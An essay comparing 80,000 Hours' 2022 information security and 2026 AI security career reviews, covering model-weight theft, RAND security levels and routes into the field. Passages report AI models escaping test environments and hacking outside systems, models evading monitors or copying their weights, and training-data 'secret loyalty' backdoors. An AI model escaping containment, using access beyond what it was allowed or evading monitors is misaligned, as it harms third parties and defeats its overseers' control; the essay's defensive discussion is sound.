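# The 80,000 Hours career review of information security: its case, its advice and its critics

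## What the review is and how it changed between 2022 and 2026

80,000 Hours is a nonprofit that gives free advice to people who want to use their careers to help solve large global problems. Ben Todd and Will MacAskill started it in 2011, when both were about to graduate from Oxford, and named it after the length of a typical working life: 40 hours a week, 50 weeks a year, for 40 years. It runs a website, a podcast, a job board and a one-to-one advising service. It is part of effective altruism, a movement whose members use evidence and reason to look for the best ways to help others. By early 2026, the nonprofit reported that its website had had more than 10 million readers and that over 3,000 people had told its staff they had changed their career plans because of it and expected to do more good as a result. Most of its money comes from Coefficient Giving, a foundation called Open Philanthropy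 until late 2025.

An 80,000 Hours career review is an article about how much good a person might do in one line of work, who would suit it and how to get into it. The organisation published a review of information security in December 2022. In June 2026 it published another, *AI security*, on a narrower subject and for a different sort of reader.

Information security, or infosec, protects information and computer systems from people who have no right to read, use, change or destroy them. Both reviews concern information that a thief could use to cause a catastrophe. In AI, the main example is model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies them can run the model without its developer's permission. In biology, the worry is more often about information hazards, which are true information that could cause harm if it spread, such as the genetic sequence of a dangerous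 virus. 80,000 Hours also uses the term "career capital" for the skills, contacts, reputation and savings that help a person do more good later.

### How 80,000 Hours rates a career

80,000 Hours ranks its top career paths by expected impact. According to its 2025 list, the ranking compares the paths for someone who would be equally good at each, and it depends on the organisation's own view of which world problems are most pressing.

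80,000 Hours ranks career paths by judgement rather than a formula. In a 2023 forum comment, Arden Koehler, the website director, described asking staff and outside advisers for their personal rankings, weighing the answers together with the previous version of the list, and making the final decision. Koehler accepted that this would give one person's views "an outsized influence". The organisation also ranks paths lower if they are too narrow for most readers to follow. It once scored something like its list of world problems numerically, but dropped the scores because they looked more precise than they were and did not really influence anyone's opinion.

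Outside experts write many of the reviews. 80,000 Hours' *Research process and principles* explains that staff check these articles but defer to the author on the research. It also says that most of the organisation's advisers share the staff's basic worldview, and that this could be a source of bias. A high rating is therefore the judgement of a fairly small and like-minded group, not a measurement. The group may well be right about information security, but agreement among its members is weaker evidence than agreement among people with more varied views would be.

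### From a forum post to a priority path

The recommendation began outside 80,000 Hours. In 2019 Claire Zabel and Luke Muehlhauser, who worked on global catastrophic risks (GCR) at Open Philanthropy, posted *Information security careers for GCR reduction* on the Effective Altruism Forum. They wrote in a personal capacity. They recommended the career partly because they feared that theft would put powerful AI systems in reckless hands and worsen a race between developers.

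The rest was about biology. Zabel and Muehlhauser argued that people who study how to prevent an engineered pandemic have to write down how one might happen. A researcher's note on a gap in existing defences, written to help close it, would be just as useful to someone who wanted to exploit it. They had the impression that many national security specialists in the field believed some states were running bioweapons programmes, and they thought states were also the most likely source of sophisticated hacking. Fear of leaks was already holding back research by Open Philanthropy and the groups it funded. The pair also needed a security expert themselves, and had looked for one without success since February 2018. Even so, they said they were wary of making strong recommendations, and that 80,000 Hours staff were considering research into the path.

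80,000 Hours first put information security on a list of promising ideas outside its "priority paths", the careers it recommended most highly, after asking six advisers which paths deserved more attention. It credited the Open Philanthropy researchers and suggested that the path might be as good as a priority path for many people, but said it had placed it lower because of its own lack of investigation. The entry also noted that Bruce Schneier, a well-known security technologist, had agreed in a podcast interview that information security would matter more and more, but doubted that it was especially important for AI and biological risk.

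The full review came out on 18 December 2022. Jarrah Bloomfield wrote it, with contributions from Jeffrey Ladish, who had co-written a forum post on information security and AI. *Information security in high-impact areas* (Bloomfield, 2022) began with the forged email that let Russian intelligence hackers into the account of John Podesta, the chair of Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign, in March 2016. The campaign's IT staff had told him it was genuine, possibly because of a typing error. Bloomfield concluded that security staff at an important organisation can affect far more than its computers.

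Bloomfield's review covered AI laboratories, biorisk researchers with harmful genetic sequences in their files, foundations that hold sensitive information about efforts to prevent human extinction, and governments with weapons technology and diplomatic secrets. Much of the practical description was of ordinary defensive work at a small nonprofit that could afford only one security specialist: setting up systems, checking configurations and persuading colleagues to put up with extra steps. The passage on AI was short, but it seems to have grown quickly. An audio narration from June 2023 has a section on "The security of advanced AI systems" that does not appear in the version 80,000 Hours cross-posted to the Effective Altruism Forum. The section was probably added in an update that the organisation described as recent in April 2023.

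Information security also became a priority path in April 2023. 80,000 Hours gave its reasons in *Why we're adding information security to our list of priority career paths*, which it first sent out as a newsletter. It already ranked AI catastrophe and pandemic viruses among the world's most pressing problems, and it argued that hackers might steal either the details of a very powerful AI model or "instructions for making a super-virus". It thought the path was underrated, so each capable newcomer could add a lot. Staff had also talked to many people at key organisations, especially AI laboratories, who often said that security roles were very important and hard to fill. Many of these employers preferred people who cared about reducing catastrophic risk. Finally, 80,000 Hours argued that people who never found such a job would still have skills that other employers pay for, citing a US Bureau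 of Labor Statistics projection that employment of information security analysts would grow by 35% between 2021 and 2031.

These reasons are not equally strong. The 35% figure covers the whole American market for security analysts, so it supports the point about fallback jobs but has little bearing on how much good anyone would do. The claim about unfilled roles is more important, and 80,000 Hours based it on conversations it reported without names or numbers.

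### The turn to advanced AI

In early 2025, 80,000 Hours announced that the whole organisation would focus on helping the world through the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most economically valuable mental work. It had ranked AI risk first since 2016, but it now thought AGI could plausibly arrive by 2030, and it wanted to act before laws and norms around the technology became fixed. Existing articles on other subjects would stay online, but new ones would have to meet a much higher standard, and staff would do "little to no investigation" into careers unrelated to AI. 80,000 Hours also suggested that individuals might consider plans that would produce results sooner.

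The information security review remained in place for more than a year after this decision. In September 2025 the path ranked fourth on the list of top careers, behind AI governance, technical AI safety research and biorisk work, and its one-line description still included protecting both AI and biotechnology. By April 2026 the 80,000 Hours site menu listed the same review, with its title unchanged, under "AI-focused career paths" and biorisk work under "Other top paths".

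A copy of 80,000 Hours' *Top career paths* from 6 June 2026 lists "AI security" as "Coming soon" and directs readers to the general information security profile in the meantime. The new review was online by 19 June. It names no author, but its acknowledgements thank six people, including Bloomfield and Koehler. Its opening replaces the Podesta email with the AI company Anthropic's decision in April 2026 to delay the release of its Mythos model because the model was finding exploitable flaws in "every major operating system and web browser".

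The new review divides the work into three areas. The first, protecting AI from outside attackers, is the closest to what Bloomfield described and includes preventing theft of model weights and sabotage of training data. The second, "AI control", guards against the AI system itself, which might get around its monitors or copy its own weights elsewhere. The third, verification, involves building ways to check that companies and governments obey rules on AI, such as hardware that reveals whether someone has moved or tampered with a chip. The table compares the two reviews.

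| | Bloomfield, 2022 | 80,000 Hours, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Intended reader | Altruistically motivated people, including students and IT workers new to security | Mainly people with professional security experience |
| Organisations to protect | AI laboratories, biorisk researchers, foundations, other nonprofits, governments | Frontier AI companies (those building the most capable models), government agencies, critical infrastructure |
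| Threats | State-backed hackers and criminals who steal, leak or extort | Outside attackers, misaligned AI, and companies or states that evade AI rules |
| Route in | A degree or a junior IT job, then a few years at an employer with good security, then a high-impact organisation | Apply for jobs now; for beginners, quick expertise in one subfield, a fellowship or a leading research group |
| Verdict | "A promising avenue"; a priority path from April 2023 | "Recommended for those with security experience" |

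The biggest change is in the intended reader. Bloomfield hoped that people who already cared about catastrophic risk would learn security. Four years later, 80,000 Hours mostly wants security professionals to move into work on those risks, because it thinks they can pick up the necessary AI knowledge faster than AI specialists can learn security, and that the problems are too urgent to wait. This fits the 2025 view that AGI might be only a few years away, since a beginner who needs several years of training could arrive too late.

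The verdict changed in the same direction. In April 2023, 80,000 Hours asked only that newcomers have some technical aptitude and expect to enjoy the work. The 2026 verdict is "Recommended for those with security experience", and a line below it includes people who can gain that experience quickly. The path's place among the top careers is harder to compare over time, because the June 2026 list had more than 20 entries and no stated ranking. Six entries, including pandemic prevention but not AI security, were labelled "Key bottleneck".

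### What became of biosecurity

Biology was half of the argument in 2019 and still prominent in 2022, when Bloomfield's reading list included a talk by the MIT professor Kevin Esvelt on why reducing biorisk takes advanced information security. The 2026 review mentions biology in only one phrase, about terrorists using a jailbroken AI model (one whose safeguards they have got around) to design a virus. In that example, the AI model is what needs securing. When the review names organisations a reader might protect, it doesn't mention biological laboratories, sequence data or pandemic researchers.

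80,000 Hours gives no reason for this in the review. It says that AI security is a broad field and that it has kept to the areas most relevant to preventing catastrophe, but the exclusion it mentions there is conventional cybersecurity work done with AI tools. The 2025 strategy is the most likely cause. 80,000 Hours had stopped investigating careers unrelated to AI, so it was not going to write a new account of security in biology laboratories, and a review retitled "AI security" had no obvious place for one.

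I would be too quick, however, to call biology out of scope.

In its 2025 announcement, 80,000 Hours still included biosecurity where it overlaps with AI, and in May 2026 it still named "AI-enabled bioattacks" among the problems it was focusing on. If AI makes it easier to turn a dangerous sequence into a weapon, a stolen sequence is more useful to the thief, and the case for guarding the laboratory's files gets stronger. When a reader of the 2025 announcement objected that the world needs biosecurity experts whether or not they see their work as connected to AI, a member of staff largely agreed and said that work on biological and nuclear risks remained "really important".

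Pandemic prevention and biosecurity also remains a top career path. Its one-line entry in the June 2026 list is about stopping a catastrophic pandemic before it starts and doesn't mention protecting data. Bloomfield's 2022 text is still the fuller guide for security professionals who would rather defend a pathogen laboratory than an AI company.

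## The case that security work reduces catastrophic risk

Supporters of the path start from the worry that a careful group will make something dangerous, such as a pathogen sequence or an AI model, and a careless or hostile group will steal it. That worry is easy to justify, but it is harder to show that defenders can stop the thieves who matter most.

### Theft and the race between developers

Training a leading AI model is very expensive, but copying one is nearly free. 80,000 Hours discussed this on its podcast with Nova DasSarma, who worked on security at Anthropic. At the time, developers were spending up to hundreds of millions of dollars to train a model, and the result might be a file of a few gigabytes that ran on an ordinary laptop. The biggest models have long been too big for laptops, but someone who steals one still avoids nearly all of the cost of training it.

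A thief also gets a more dangerous product than a customer does. A company that sells access to its model can refuse requests, watch for misuse and close accounts, but it has none of these controls over a stolen copy. In their early 2025 talk *The AI Security Landscape*, Lahav and Nevo said that anyone with full access to a model can remove many of its built-in safeguards fairly easily. Thieves also have no reputation or sales to protect, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists those among the pressures that lead companies to release models safely.

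In 2019, Zabel and Muehlhauser worried that stolen AI could end up with reckless owners, and that theft could worsen a race between developers. Both fears concerned the first use of transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. A thief might deploy it first, or developers in a hurry might deploy it too early, leaving too little time for safety research. Zabel and Muehlhauser don't explain why theft would speed up a race, but presumably their reasoning is that a company two years ahead of its rivals can spend some of that time on testing. Waiting would be riskier if a rival could steal the lead overnight.

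The claim about races is more speculative, because spying can also make a race less intense. A commenter on Jeffrey Ladish and Lennart Heim's 2022 forum post pointed out that developers who know their rivals are far behind have less reason to cut corners. The commenter still expected better security to do more good than harm.

The claim about theft depends on how far secret models are ahead of the ones anyone can download, because a thief gains little by stealing a secret model if a free one is nearly as good. In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres, Thiergart (2025) argued that security would still matter if Chinese developers caught up and published their models, because close rivals have more reason to sabotage each other. Once AI does most AI research, a developer that loses a few weeks to sabotage might never recover its position.

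Anthropic's Mythos is 80,000 Hours' example of how much a secret model can matter. In April 2026, Anthropic held back the public release but gave a few partners access so they could find and fix flaws in critical software. The team behind the Firefox browser fixed more security bugs in its first month with Mythos than in the whole previous year. Eight weeks later Anthropic released a public version, Fable, and within days the US government forced the company to disable it on national security grounds. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that people, including Anthropic, dispute how dangerous the public version was, and that AI may not help attackers more than defenders. Still, the head start Anthropic gave defenders was useful only if attackers couldn't get the model too.

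### How much one slip can matter

Bloomfield used the Podesta email to show how much can depend on one mistake. Charles Delavan, a campaign aide, called the forged message "legitimate". He later told the *New York Times* that he had recognised it as a fake, because the campaign was getting dozens of them, and had meant to type "illegitimate". His reply included a safe link for changing the password, but Podesta or someone on his staff seems to have clicked the link in the forgery instead. The hackers got about 60,000 emails covering a decade and leaked them in the last weeks of the election.

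This is good evidence about how breaches happen, but much weaker evidence about what one more security specialist could achieve. Bloomfield claims only that the leak may have contributed to Clinton's defeat, which nobody can test. The campaign already had people checking suspicious emails, and one of them, by his own account, judged the email correctly. A better-trained person could have made the same typo. The campaign needed a system in which one wrong word couldn't expose a whole account, and building such systems is the part of the job that Bloomfield emphasises.

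The harm also differed in kind, because the emails embarrassed a campaign, while a stolen model or genetic sequence would give the thief a new capability.

### Dangerous findings in biology

The argument about biology has fewer steps because it doesn't depend on a race. A single theft of a researcher's notes on gaps in pandemic defences could be enough to enable a catastrophe. Zabel and Muehlhauser worried that synthetic biology would make sophisticated weapons cheaper and so make bioweapons programmes more attractive to states. Nobody can take back a dangerous genetic sequence once it has spread. Security staff could also help even if they never stop a theft, because researchers who trust their storage can study subjects they now avoid for fear of leaks.

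Zabel and Muehlhauser gave no example of a theft like this. A thief would also need a laboratory and skilled people to turn a sequence into a living pathogen, while someone with stolen weights needs only computers. Biologists can also leave the most dangerous details unwritten, a protection that AI companies lack.

### Sabotage, broken agreements and AI that misbehaves

In 2026, 80,000 Hours extended the argument beyond theft. It still put outside attackers first, but it was now also concerned about what they might do to a model without stealing it. An attacker who tampers with training data could give a model a "secret loyalty", so that it quietly works for the attacker after the developer deploys it in an army or a power grid.

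The organisation also argued that countries won't agree to limit AI development if they can't check on each other. A government that suspects its rival of training a powerful model in secret has little reason to slow down. Security specialists would design the checks, which would have to work against a government trying to cheat. Zabel and Muehlhauser had made a similar suggestion in 2019, which included zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method for proving a claim without revealing the information behind it. This part of the case depends more on politics than the others do, since good inspection tools are of little use if no government wants a treaty.

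The last danger is the AI system itself. A model working inside a company may have wider access than any employee and act faster than people can intervene. Developers also increasingly use such models to build the next ones. 80,000 Hours wants security professionals to treat a misaligned model, one pursuing goals its users didn't intend, much as they would treat a hostile insider. In June 2026 it added the caveat that AI systems could not yet carry out sophisticated attacks from start to finish without human help.

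That qualification was out of date within weeks. In July, OpenAI said that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI blames hacking event on its AI models going rogue*). The same models had also got into a customer's account on the cloud platform Modal, according to *OpenAI Models Accessed Cloud Platform Before Hugging Face Hack* (Claims Journal, 2026).

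Anthropic then searched its own records, and by September it had found four incidents in which Claude models entered real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The models worked alone for 10 to 34 hours at a time. One incident happened in January 2026, five months before 80,000 Hours published its review, but nobody at Anthropic noticed it until August.

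These cases are limited evidence. People had instructed the Claude models to attack something and had switched off the safeguards of the released versions. Anthropic found that the models kept to their assigned tasks and never tried to hide what they had done. But it called the incidents serious and withdrew its earlier claim that the models had simply believed they were in a simulation, because the models had tended to explain away evidence that they weren't. This is Anthropic's account of its own products, although METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has agreed to investigate independently.

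The most useful detail for the career argument is that Anthropic believes none of its four incidents would have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. Checking for that kind of isolation is ordinary security work. OpenAI's case is more troubling because its models escaped an environment meant to contain them.

### Can defenders keep a state out?

In their 2022 post, Ladish, then on Anthropic's security team, and Heim, who worked on AI governance, explained why AI developers are hard to defend. The paper on GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, had 31 authors, and every developer on such a project has a laptop and some access to the model. The code usually runs on cloud computers, and the core of the Linux operating system alone has more than 20 million lines, any of which could contain a flaw. Suppliers can introduce more flaws, and people are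 generally the weakest point. They thought a developer could keep out ordinary criminals with some difficulty, but that keeping out a state would be extremely hard. They noted that even the Manhattan Project had failed to protect its secrets.

The commenter who had defended some kinds of spying agreed about criminals but saw no way to stop the best-resourced states from taking at least the source code. Such states can recruit an employee or tamper with a supplier's product. The commenter suspected that governments would have to restrain one another through measures such as treaties or the threat of retaliation.

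Ladish replied that it was "an untested hypothesis" that enough money and the right conditions could secure such a system. The hypothesis was worth testing, Ladish said, because a negative result would rule out many strategies for making AI safe. When another reader doubted that even the biggest technology companies could stop a major power, Ladish agreed that an ordinary small or medium-sized company couldn't, but thought an extraordinary effort might succeed.

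This is a good reason for society to try. It gives an individual rather less reason to expect that the attempt will work.

In 2024, Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, made the question more precise in *Securing AI Model Weights*. They consulted about 30 experts, identified 38 kinds of attack and estimated which attackers could carry out each. They then defined five security levels, based on the strongest attacker a system could probably stop.

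| Level | Attackers the system should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals who make a moderate effort or attack many targets at once |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by the most capable hacking organisations, chiefly those of states |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by those same organisations |

The step from SL3 to SL5 is very large. Lahav and Nevo said that SL3 broadly keeps out everyone except states, and that a company would need SL5 to be secure against China. People from the intelligence community had told them that the Chinese state employs more than 100,000 hackers. States may also have methods that nobody else knows about. Since the Second World War, many states had been reading information from the electromagnetic signals that machines give off, but the technique only became widely known when a researcher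 published it in 1985.

AI companies don't publish their security levels, so outsiders have to estimate them. In May 2025, Thiergart guessed that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with a few starting on SL4 and some much further behind. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay published in mid-2026, put the leading companies at roughly SL3.

Anthropic's own statements fit that estimate. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), the company's security standard covers criminals, terrorists, corporate spies, its own employees and state programmes that use broad, untargeted methods. It doesn't cover states that single the company out. Anthropic says in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, updated in October 2026, that it cannot promise any specific level of effectiveness against future attackers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* noted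 that some developers have made no public commitments on security. SL3 is therefore a reasonable guess for the better-defended companies, though it is based on people's impressions rather than any published test.

### What outsiders have already taken

Several recent breaches required far less than a superpower's resources. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that only selected companies would get access to Mythos, a model it considered dangerous. That limit failed the same day, when a handful of people in a private online forum gained access, and they kept using the model for at least two weeks. Reuters' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026) attributes the story to documents and a person familiar with the matter, and adds that Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through an outside vendor. According to Fortune (2026), one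 member of the group worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group guessed where to find the model using information that hackers had earlier stolen from Mercor, a training start-up. Neither outlet reported that the group had copied the weights, and it apparently launched no cyberattacks.

Fireworks AI, which provides AI systems and tools to more than 10,000 customers, suffered two breaches in October 2026. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) reports that a criminal group took account details and digital credentials in the first. In the second, attackers got in through a cloud provider and took datasets and other AI-related data. The company disclosed both breaches itself.

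A third case involved distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on another model's answers. According to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026), three US security agencies said in September 2026 that six Chinese AI firms had used large-scale distillation to copy abilities from American models, including Claude and GPT. Distillation does not require access to the weights, so even a perfectly guarded data centre would not have stopped the firms.

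None of these cases is a known theft of a leading company's weights by a state. That is only mildly reassuring, because a state that had stolen weights would have good reason to keep it secret. The cases do show that security staff have plenty to do whether or not anyone can stop a superpower, since contractors' access and suppliers' machines are familiar problems with known remedies.

### Weights, ideas and time

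Weights may be easier to protect than the ideas behind them. They form a very large file, so if a defender physically limits how much data can leave the machines that hold them, a thief who breaks in would still struggle to get the file out. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft, includes this measure, along with networks that have no outside connection. Its acknowledgements include Bloomfield, who had joined Anthropic by then.

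A new training method, on the other hand, may be only a few lines of code. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) describes knowledge scattered through documents, messages and people's heads, some of which a spy could pick up from a short conversation or a glance at a screen. The commenter's 2022 doubt about source code still looks well founded.

Even for weights, SL5 is still only a plan. Thiergart and colleagues want systems that could withstand an operation comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. They leave open whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help, and whether long-distance connections between sites can be secured against a state. They aim for companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029.

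That may be too late. In the draft, SL5 is mainly meant to protect a company close to fully automating AI research, and Anthropic thinks its systems could plausibly do the work of large, top-tier research teams as soon as early 2027. In May 2026 the company doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years. By October it had built a prototype and planned to run some of its systems in isolation soon, but it had concentrated on measuring how much isolation reduces productivity and done less on physical security.

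Many specialists now share the commenter's view that companies can't manage this alone. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 20 experts, who consistently reported that states were already targeting American AI. Their top priority was a national strategy for deterring theft and sabotage. Several of the paper's authors work for Irregular, which sells security testing to AI developers, and they disclose that the company could profit from some of their recommendations. But only governments can supply deterrence. It would also work better alongside strong defences, which would leave fewer states capable of theft and so make it easier for a government to threaten the culprit.

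## Who should enter, and how

Designing defences that could withstand attacks by a state requires people who have already protected large systems. The two reviews give much the same advice to experienced engineers who want to do this work, but their advice to students differs greatly.

### Learning the trade first

In 2022, Bloomfield suggested that readers try the work before committing to it. Free websites such as OverTheWire and HackTheBox teach simple attacks on practice systems, and many universities have teams that compete in hacking contests. Readers can also inspect the traffic on their own computer, or build a web server and try to secure it. People who like working out how computer systems function, or how they might fail, will probably suit the field, although Bloomfield thought a person could start without either interest. Bloomfield considered good communication as important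 to the job as technical understanding.

The traditional route into information security is a degree in computer science or a related subject, with courses on networks, operating systems and hardware and at least one on machine learning. Many employers still ask for a degree, but Bloomfield knew of plenty of successful practitioners without one. People without a degree can start on an IT help desk or in a junior software job and move into security later. A certificate such as CompTIA Security+ may help them get that first job, though Bloomfield treated certificates as optional and warned that some are expensive. When a forum reader asked whether the review was meant to encourage people to go to university, its editor answered that the choice depends on the individual.

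For a first security job, Bloomfield preferred broad defensive roles, such as security analyst or security engineer, to penetration testing, in which clients pay someone to break into their systems. Testers see less of an organisation's overall security and don't learn how hard their recommendations are to carry out. A commenter with more than six years in the field also cautioned against "practicing attacking for years as preparation for defending". The commenter objected to treating information security as one profession. Writing antivirus software is a different job from checking that an organisation has set it up correctly, and the commenter thought effective altruist organisations mainly needed people for the second.

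Beginners should then spend a few years with an employer that already does security well, where they can ask experienced colleagues what is realistic. Small nonprofits rarely have anyone to teach them. Bloomfield recommended technology and financial companies, security firms and specialist government agencies. Zabel and Muehlhauser had suggested something similar in 2019, naming Google and the US National Security Agency. One commenter, who had run security at a start-up, doubted that government would offer juniors good mentoring or much variety. One of the pair replied that a person with a security clearance might learn classified methods of defending against state attackers.

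Bloomfield's list of first employers also includes consulting firms, which are a riskier choice. A company often buys security advice because it has no expert of its own, so it can't easily tell good advice from bad. A junior consultant could spend two years writing reports that satisfy clients without learning whether the reports made anyone safer. Firms that do difficult technical work are a better choice. The commenter who doubted government jobs named Trail of Bits and NCC Group as places to gain experience that is hard to get elsewhere.

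### Applying now

In 2026, 80,000 Hours told experienced security professionals to apply for jobs straight away and learn about AI as they went. Those who want some preparation can attend a conference, take a week-long bootcamp or join a fellowship. The *Heron AI Security Fellowship*, for example, lasts four months and takes 8 to 30 hours a week, so some participants could keep their jobs. For the round that closed in December 2025, applicants needed a strong background in cybersecurity or cryptography but no experience of AI. Anthropic's *Join our team* page also lists a fellowship in AI security.

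The 2026 review calls for people who understand how states attack, people who can design and test secure hardware, cryptographers who can prove where an AI system's output came from, and network specialists who can protect model weights and data centres. Red-teaming (attacking a system with its owner's permission to test its defences) and threat modelling (working out which dangers matter most) are also useful skills. The worst shortages are in infrastructure security, verification and hardware. People who combine deep security experience with a real understanding of machine learning are even rarer.

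Many of the jobs are in engineering and defence, from security engineer to chief information security officer, the executive in charge of an organisation's security. 80,000 Hours also wants researchers who can choose their own questions, because many problems in the field have no established method. It encourages founders to build security products that the market has neglected, and advisers to help policymakers write rules that engineers can enforce. Others could train newcomers or organise peer review. Foundations that fund the field struggle to hire grantmakers and don't require grantmaking experience.

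The 2026 review lists different signs of fit from Bloomfield's. People must be able to set their own direction, because their managers and colleagues may know little about security, and must accept that some of what they build will never get much use. It helps to be able to work in the United States or, failing that, Britain, and to qualify for a security clearance. Zabel and Muehlhauser had also wanted discreet people who could do confidential work for long periods. When asked how much talent the training required, one of them thought it would rule out people who had struggled with maths at school but didn't require exceptional talent.

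Beginners can specialise in something as narrow as one way of verifying hardware, join a technical AI fellowship such as MATS, Astra or SPAR, or work with a research group such as Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute.

This advice fits poorly with the rest of the review. 80,000 Hours prefers professionals partly because a security mindset "takes time and practice to develop", and a beginner who has studied one technique for six months is unlikely to have one. Narrow expertise may be enough for a research project, but someone defending a whole company needs to know where else an attacker might get in.

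### A graduate and an engineer

Suppose two people read both reviews in December 2026. One has just finished a computing degree and has never had a full-time job. The other has worked in cloud security for eight years.

On Bloomfield's advice, the graduate applies for jobs as a security analyst, perhaps at a bank, and takes an ordinary IT job if those applications fail. Finding that first job may be harder than it was in 2022, because AI tools now do much of the routine checking of alerts and logs that juniors used to do, according to ISC2's *Rethinking AI Impact on Cybersecurity Roles* (2026). After three years, at the end of 2029, the graduate has a broad grounding and starts looking for a more important organisation to protect.

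Under the 2026 advice, the same graduate picks a subject such as tamper-proof chips and applies for fellowships, and might be doing AI security research during 2027. But if every application fails, the graduate is left with specialised knowledge that few ordinary employers want. It would be sensible to apply for fellowships and analyst jobs at the same time, and to take an analyst job if no fellowship comes through. The graduate could then keep the research route open by working on AI security in the evenings.

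The engineer can skip Bloomfield's years of training and start by choosing an employer. One option is to become the only security specialist at a biosecurity nonprofit, which would mean looking after everything from laptops to user accounts and learning enough about pandemics to know which leaks would be dangerous. Following the 2026 review's advice, the engineer would instead join an AI company or one of the institutes and start-ups around it. Suitable jobs come up there. When Anthropic hired a new security chief, the technology news site The Stack reported that the company also had openings in cloud security architecture and incident response.

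So the engineer mainly has to decide which cause to serve. The graduate has to decide whether to accept a slow start in return for broader skills, and the answer depends heavily on how soon AI becomes dangerous.

### Is concern or skill harder to find?

Bloomfield argued that someone who understands an organisation's cause can do much more good there than a hire who doesn't, because standard security advice is for companies that want to make money and satisfy regulators. If this is right, it makes sense to train people who already worry about catastrophe, but if security skill is scarcer than that worry, it makes more sense to persuade experienced security professionals to share it.

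The longest account of an employer struggling to hire describes Open Philanthropy's unsuccessful search, begun in February 2018, for a full-time expert to help its grantees judge which security measures were worth having and put them in place. Zabel and Muehlhauser explained that good candidates could run large teams elsewhere for six- or seven-figure pay, and that a job at a foundation would do less for their reputation. The work also didn't match a standard job title. Open Philanthropy knew too little about security to assess applicants with confidence, and it was wary of giving a newcomer access to secrets. It also worried that grantees would feel obliged to work with anyone their funder hired.

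Most of these difficulties came from the job and the employer. A candidate who cared about catastrophic risk might have minded them less, as Zabel and Muehlhauser expected, but that doesn't show an ordinary professional would have done the work badly.

Their replies to commenters support Bloomfield's case more. They had tried several security consultants, none of whom met their needs, and struggled to find experts who could readily adapt to unusual threats. Another commenter had hired consultants a couple of times and found it no harder than hiring usually is. The two accounts are compatible, because the commenter was thinking of tasks such as encrypting cloud servers, while Open Philanthropy wanted someone to imagine how a state might attack a biosecurity researcher and then design defences against such an attack.

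Bloomfield gave two more examples after a forum reader asked why organisations couldn't simply explain their concerns to a contractor. In the first, a company with altruistic goals hired contractors to protect its mission. The contractors wrote policies designed to reassure customers, and told staff not to be the reason the company lost a sale. The company had explained its motives clearly, but Bloomfield thought the contractors might not have believed the explanation, because so many businesses claim to care about more than money.

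In the second, the security chief of a large technology company recommended that AI developers buy insurance against a breach. Bloomfield objected that insurance wouldn't help the people a stolen model might harm. The security chief first pointed out that nobody could sue the developer for that harm, but then agreed with Bloomfield.

These two anecdotes come from someone who had already taken a side. The security chief accepted the point within a single conversation, which suggests that some professionals could learn to think about wider harms quite quickly, but the contractors missed it even after an explanation. Bloomfield accepted that contractors could do well-defined technical tasks, but saw a difficulty with work that depends on judgement about the mission.

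In 2023, 80,000 Hours reported that many employers wanted people who cared about catastrophe, but an employer may prefer such people without needing them.

### Could a consultancy do the job?

The reader who had questioned Bloomfield drew a different conclusion from the examples. If contractors have the skill but misunderstand what is needed, a small consultancy could teach many organisations how to choose and brief them, and relatively few people would need to train in security. Mental health also matters a great deal to people trying to do good, the reader argued, but that is not a reason for many of them to become psychiatrists.

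The commenter who had warned against years of attack practice replied that every organisation needs someone in-house with responsibility for security and the power to make decisions. Consultancies usually don't take on that responsibility, though one could help find the right person. The commenter wanted heads of security who could tell a chief executive how little it would cost a thief to steal everything, and then suggest protections that wouldn't annoy the staff too much.

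The consultancy idea is persuasive for small nonprofits. An organisation with ten employees may not have enough work for a full-time specialist, and a shared adviser would learn from every client's mistakes. But a frontier AI company needs people who work on its systems every day and know them in detail, and an outside adviser can't provide that.

A third commenter in the exchange agreed about heads of security but raised a problem for Bloomfield's route, which is that such people tend to be senior, the whole industry has too few of them, and effective altruists tend to be young. A commenter on the 2019 post had made much the same point and suggested that it might be worth the movement's effort to interest established professionals in catastrophic risk. That commenter suspected that it was harder to become good at security than at machine learning, but added that many security people they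 knew thought effective altruists were wrong about these risks.

### The shortage in AI security

Abbey Chaver of Coefficient Giving has since tried to estimate how many people work on the security problems that matter most for advanced AI. She shortlisted neglected problems and estimated how many people had contributed to each.

| Problem | Estimated contributors |
|---|---|
| Preventing theft of model weights and algorithms | 30–40 |
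| Preventing tampering with models | 30–50 |
| Controlling who can use powerful models | 2–10 |
| Verifying how developers use computing power | 20–30 |
| Getting work safely from AI systems that may be untrustworthy | 5–15 |
| Detecting and stopping AI systems that escape control | 1–5 |

She put the total at about 120 people, equivalent to 40 to 60 working full-time. For comparison, she estimated that 150 to 200 people were working to protect critical infrastructure from AI-assisted attacks.

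Chaver called her investigation relatively shallow. She listed organisations and estimated how many relevant staff each had, but thought she had probably missed independent and unpublished work. A low headcount could also reflect a lack of jobs or money rather than a shortage of skilled people.

Her list of the people the field lacks is more direct evidence. It includes mid-career security engineers from frontier AI companies, the largest cloud providers or national security, and people who know the hardware and infrastructure that AI runs on. It also includes people who can write technical standards or win support for them, and leaders who can start new projects. A recent graduate fits none of these descriptions. The engineer in the example would fit after eight years at a large cloud provider, but less clearly after eight years at a company that only rents servers from one.

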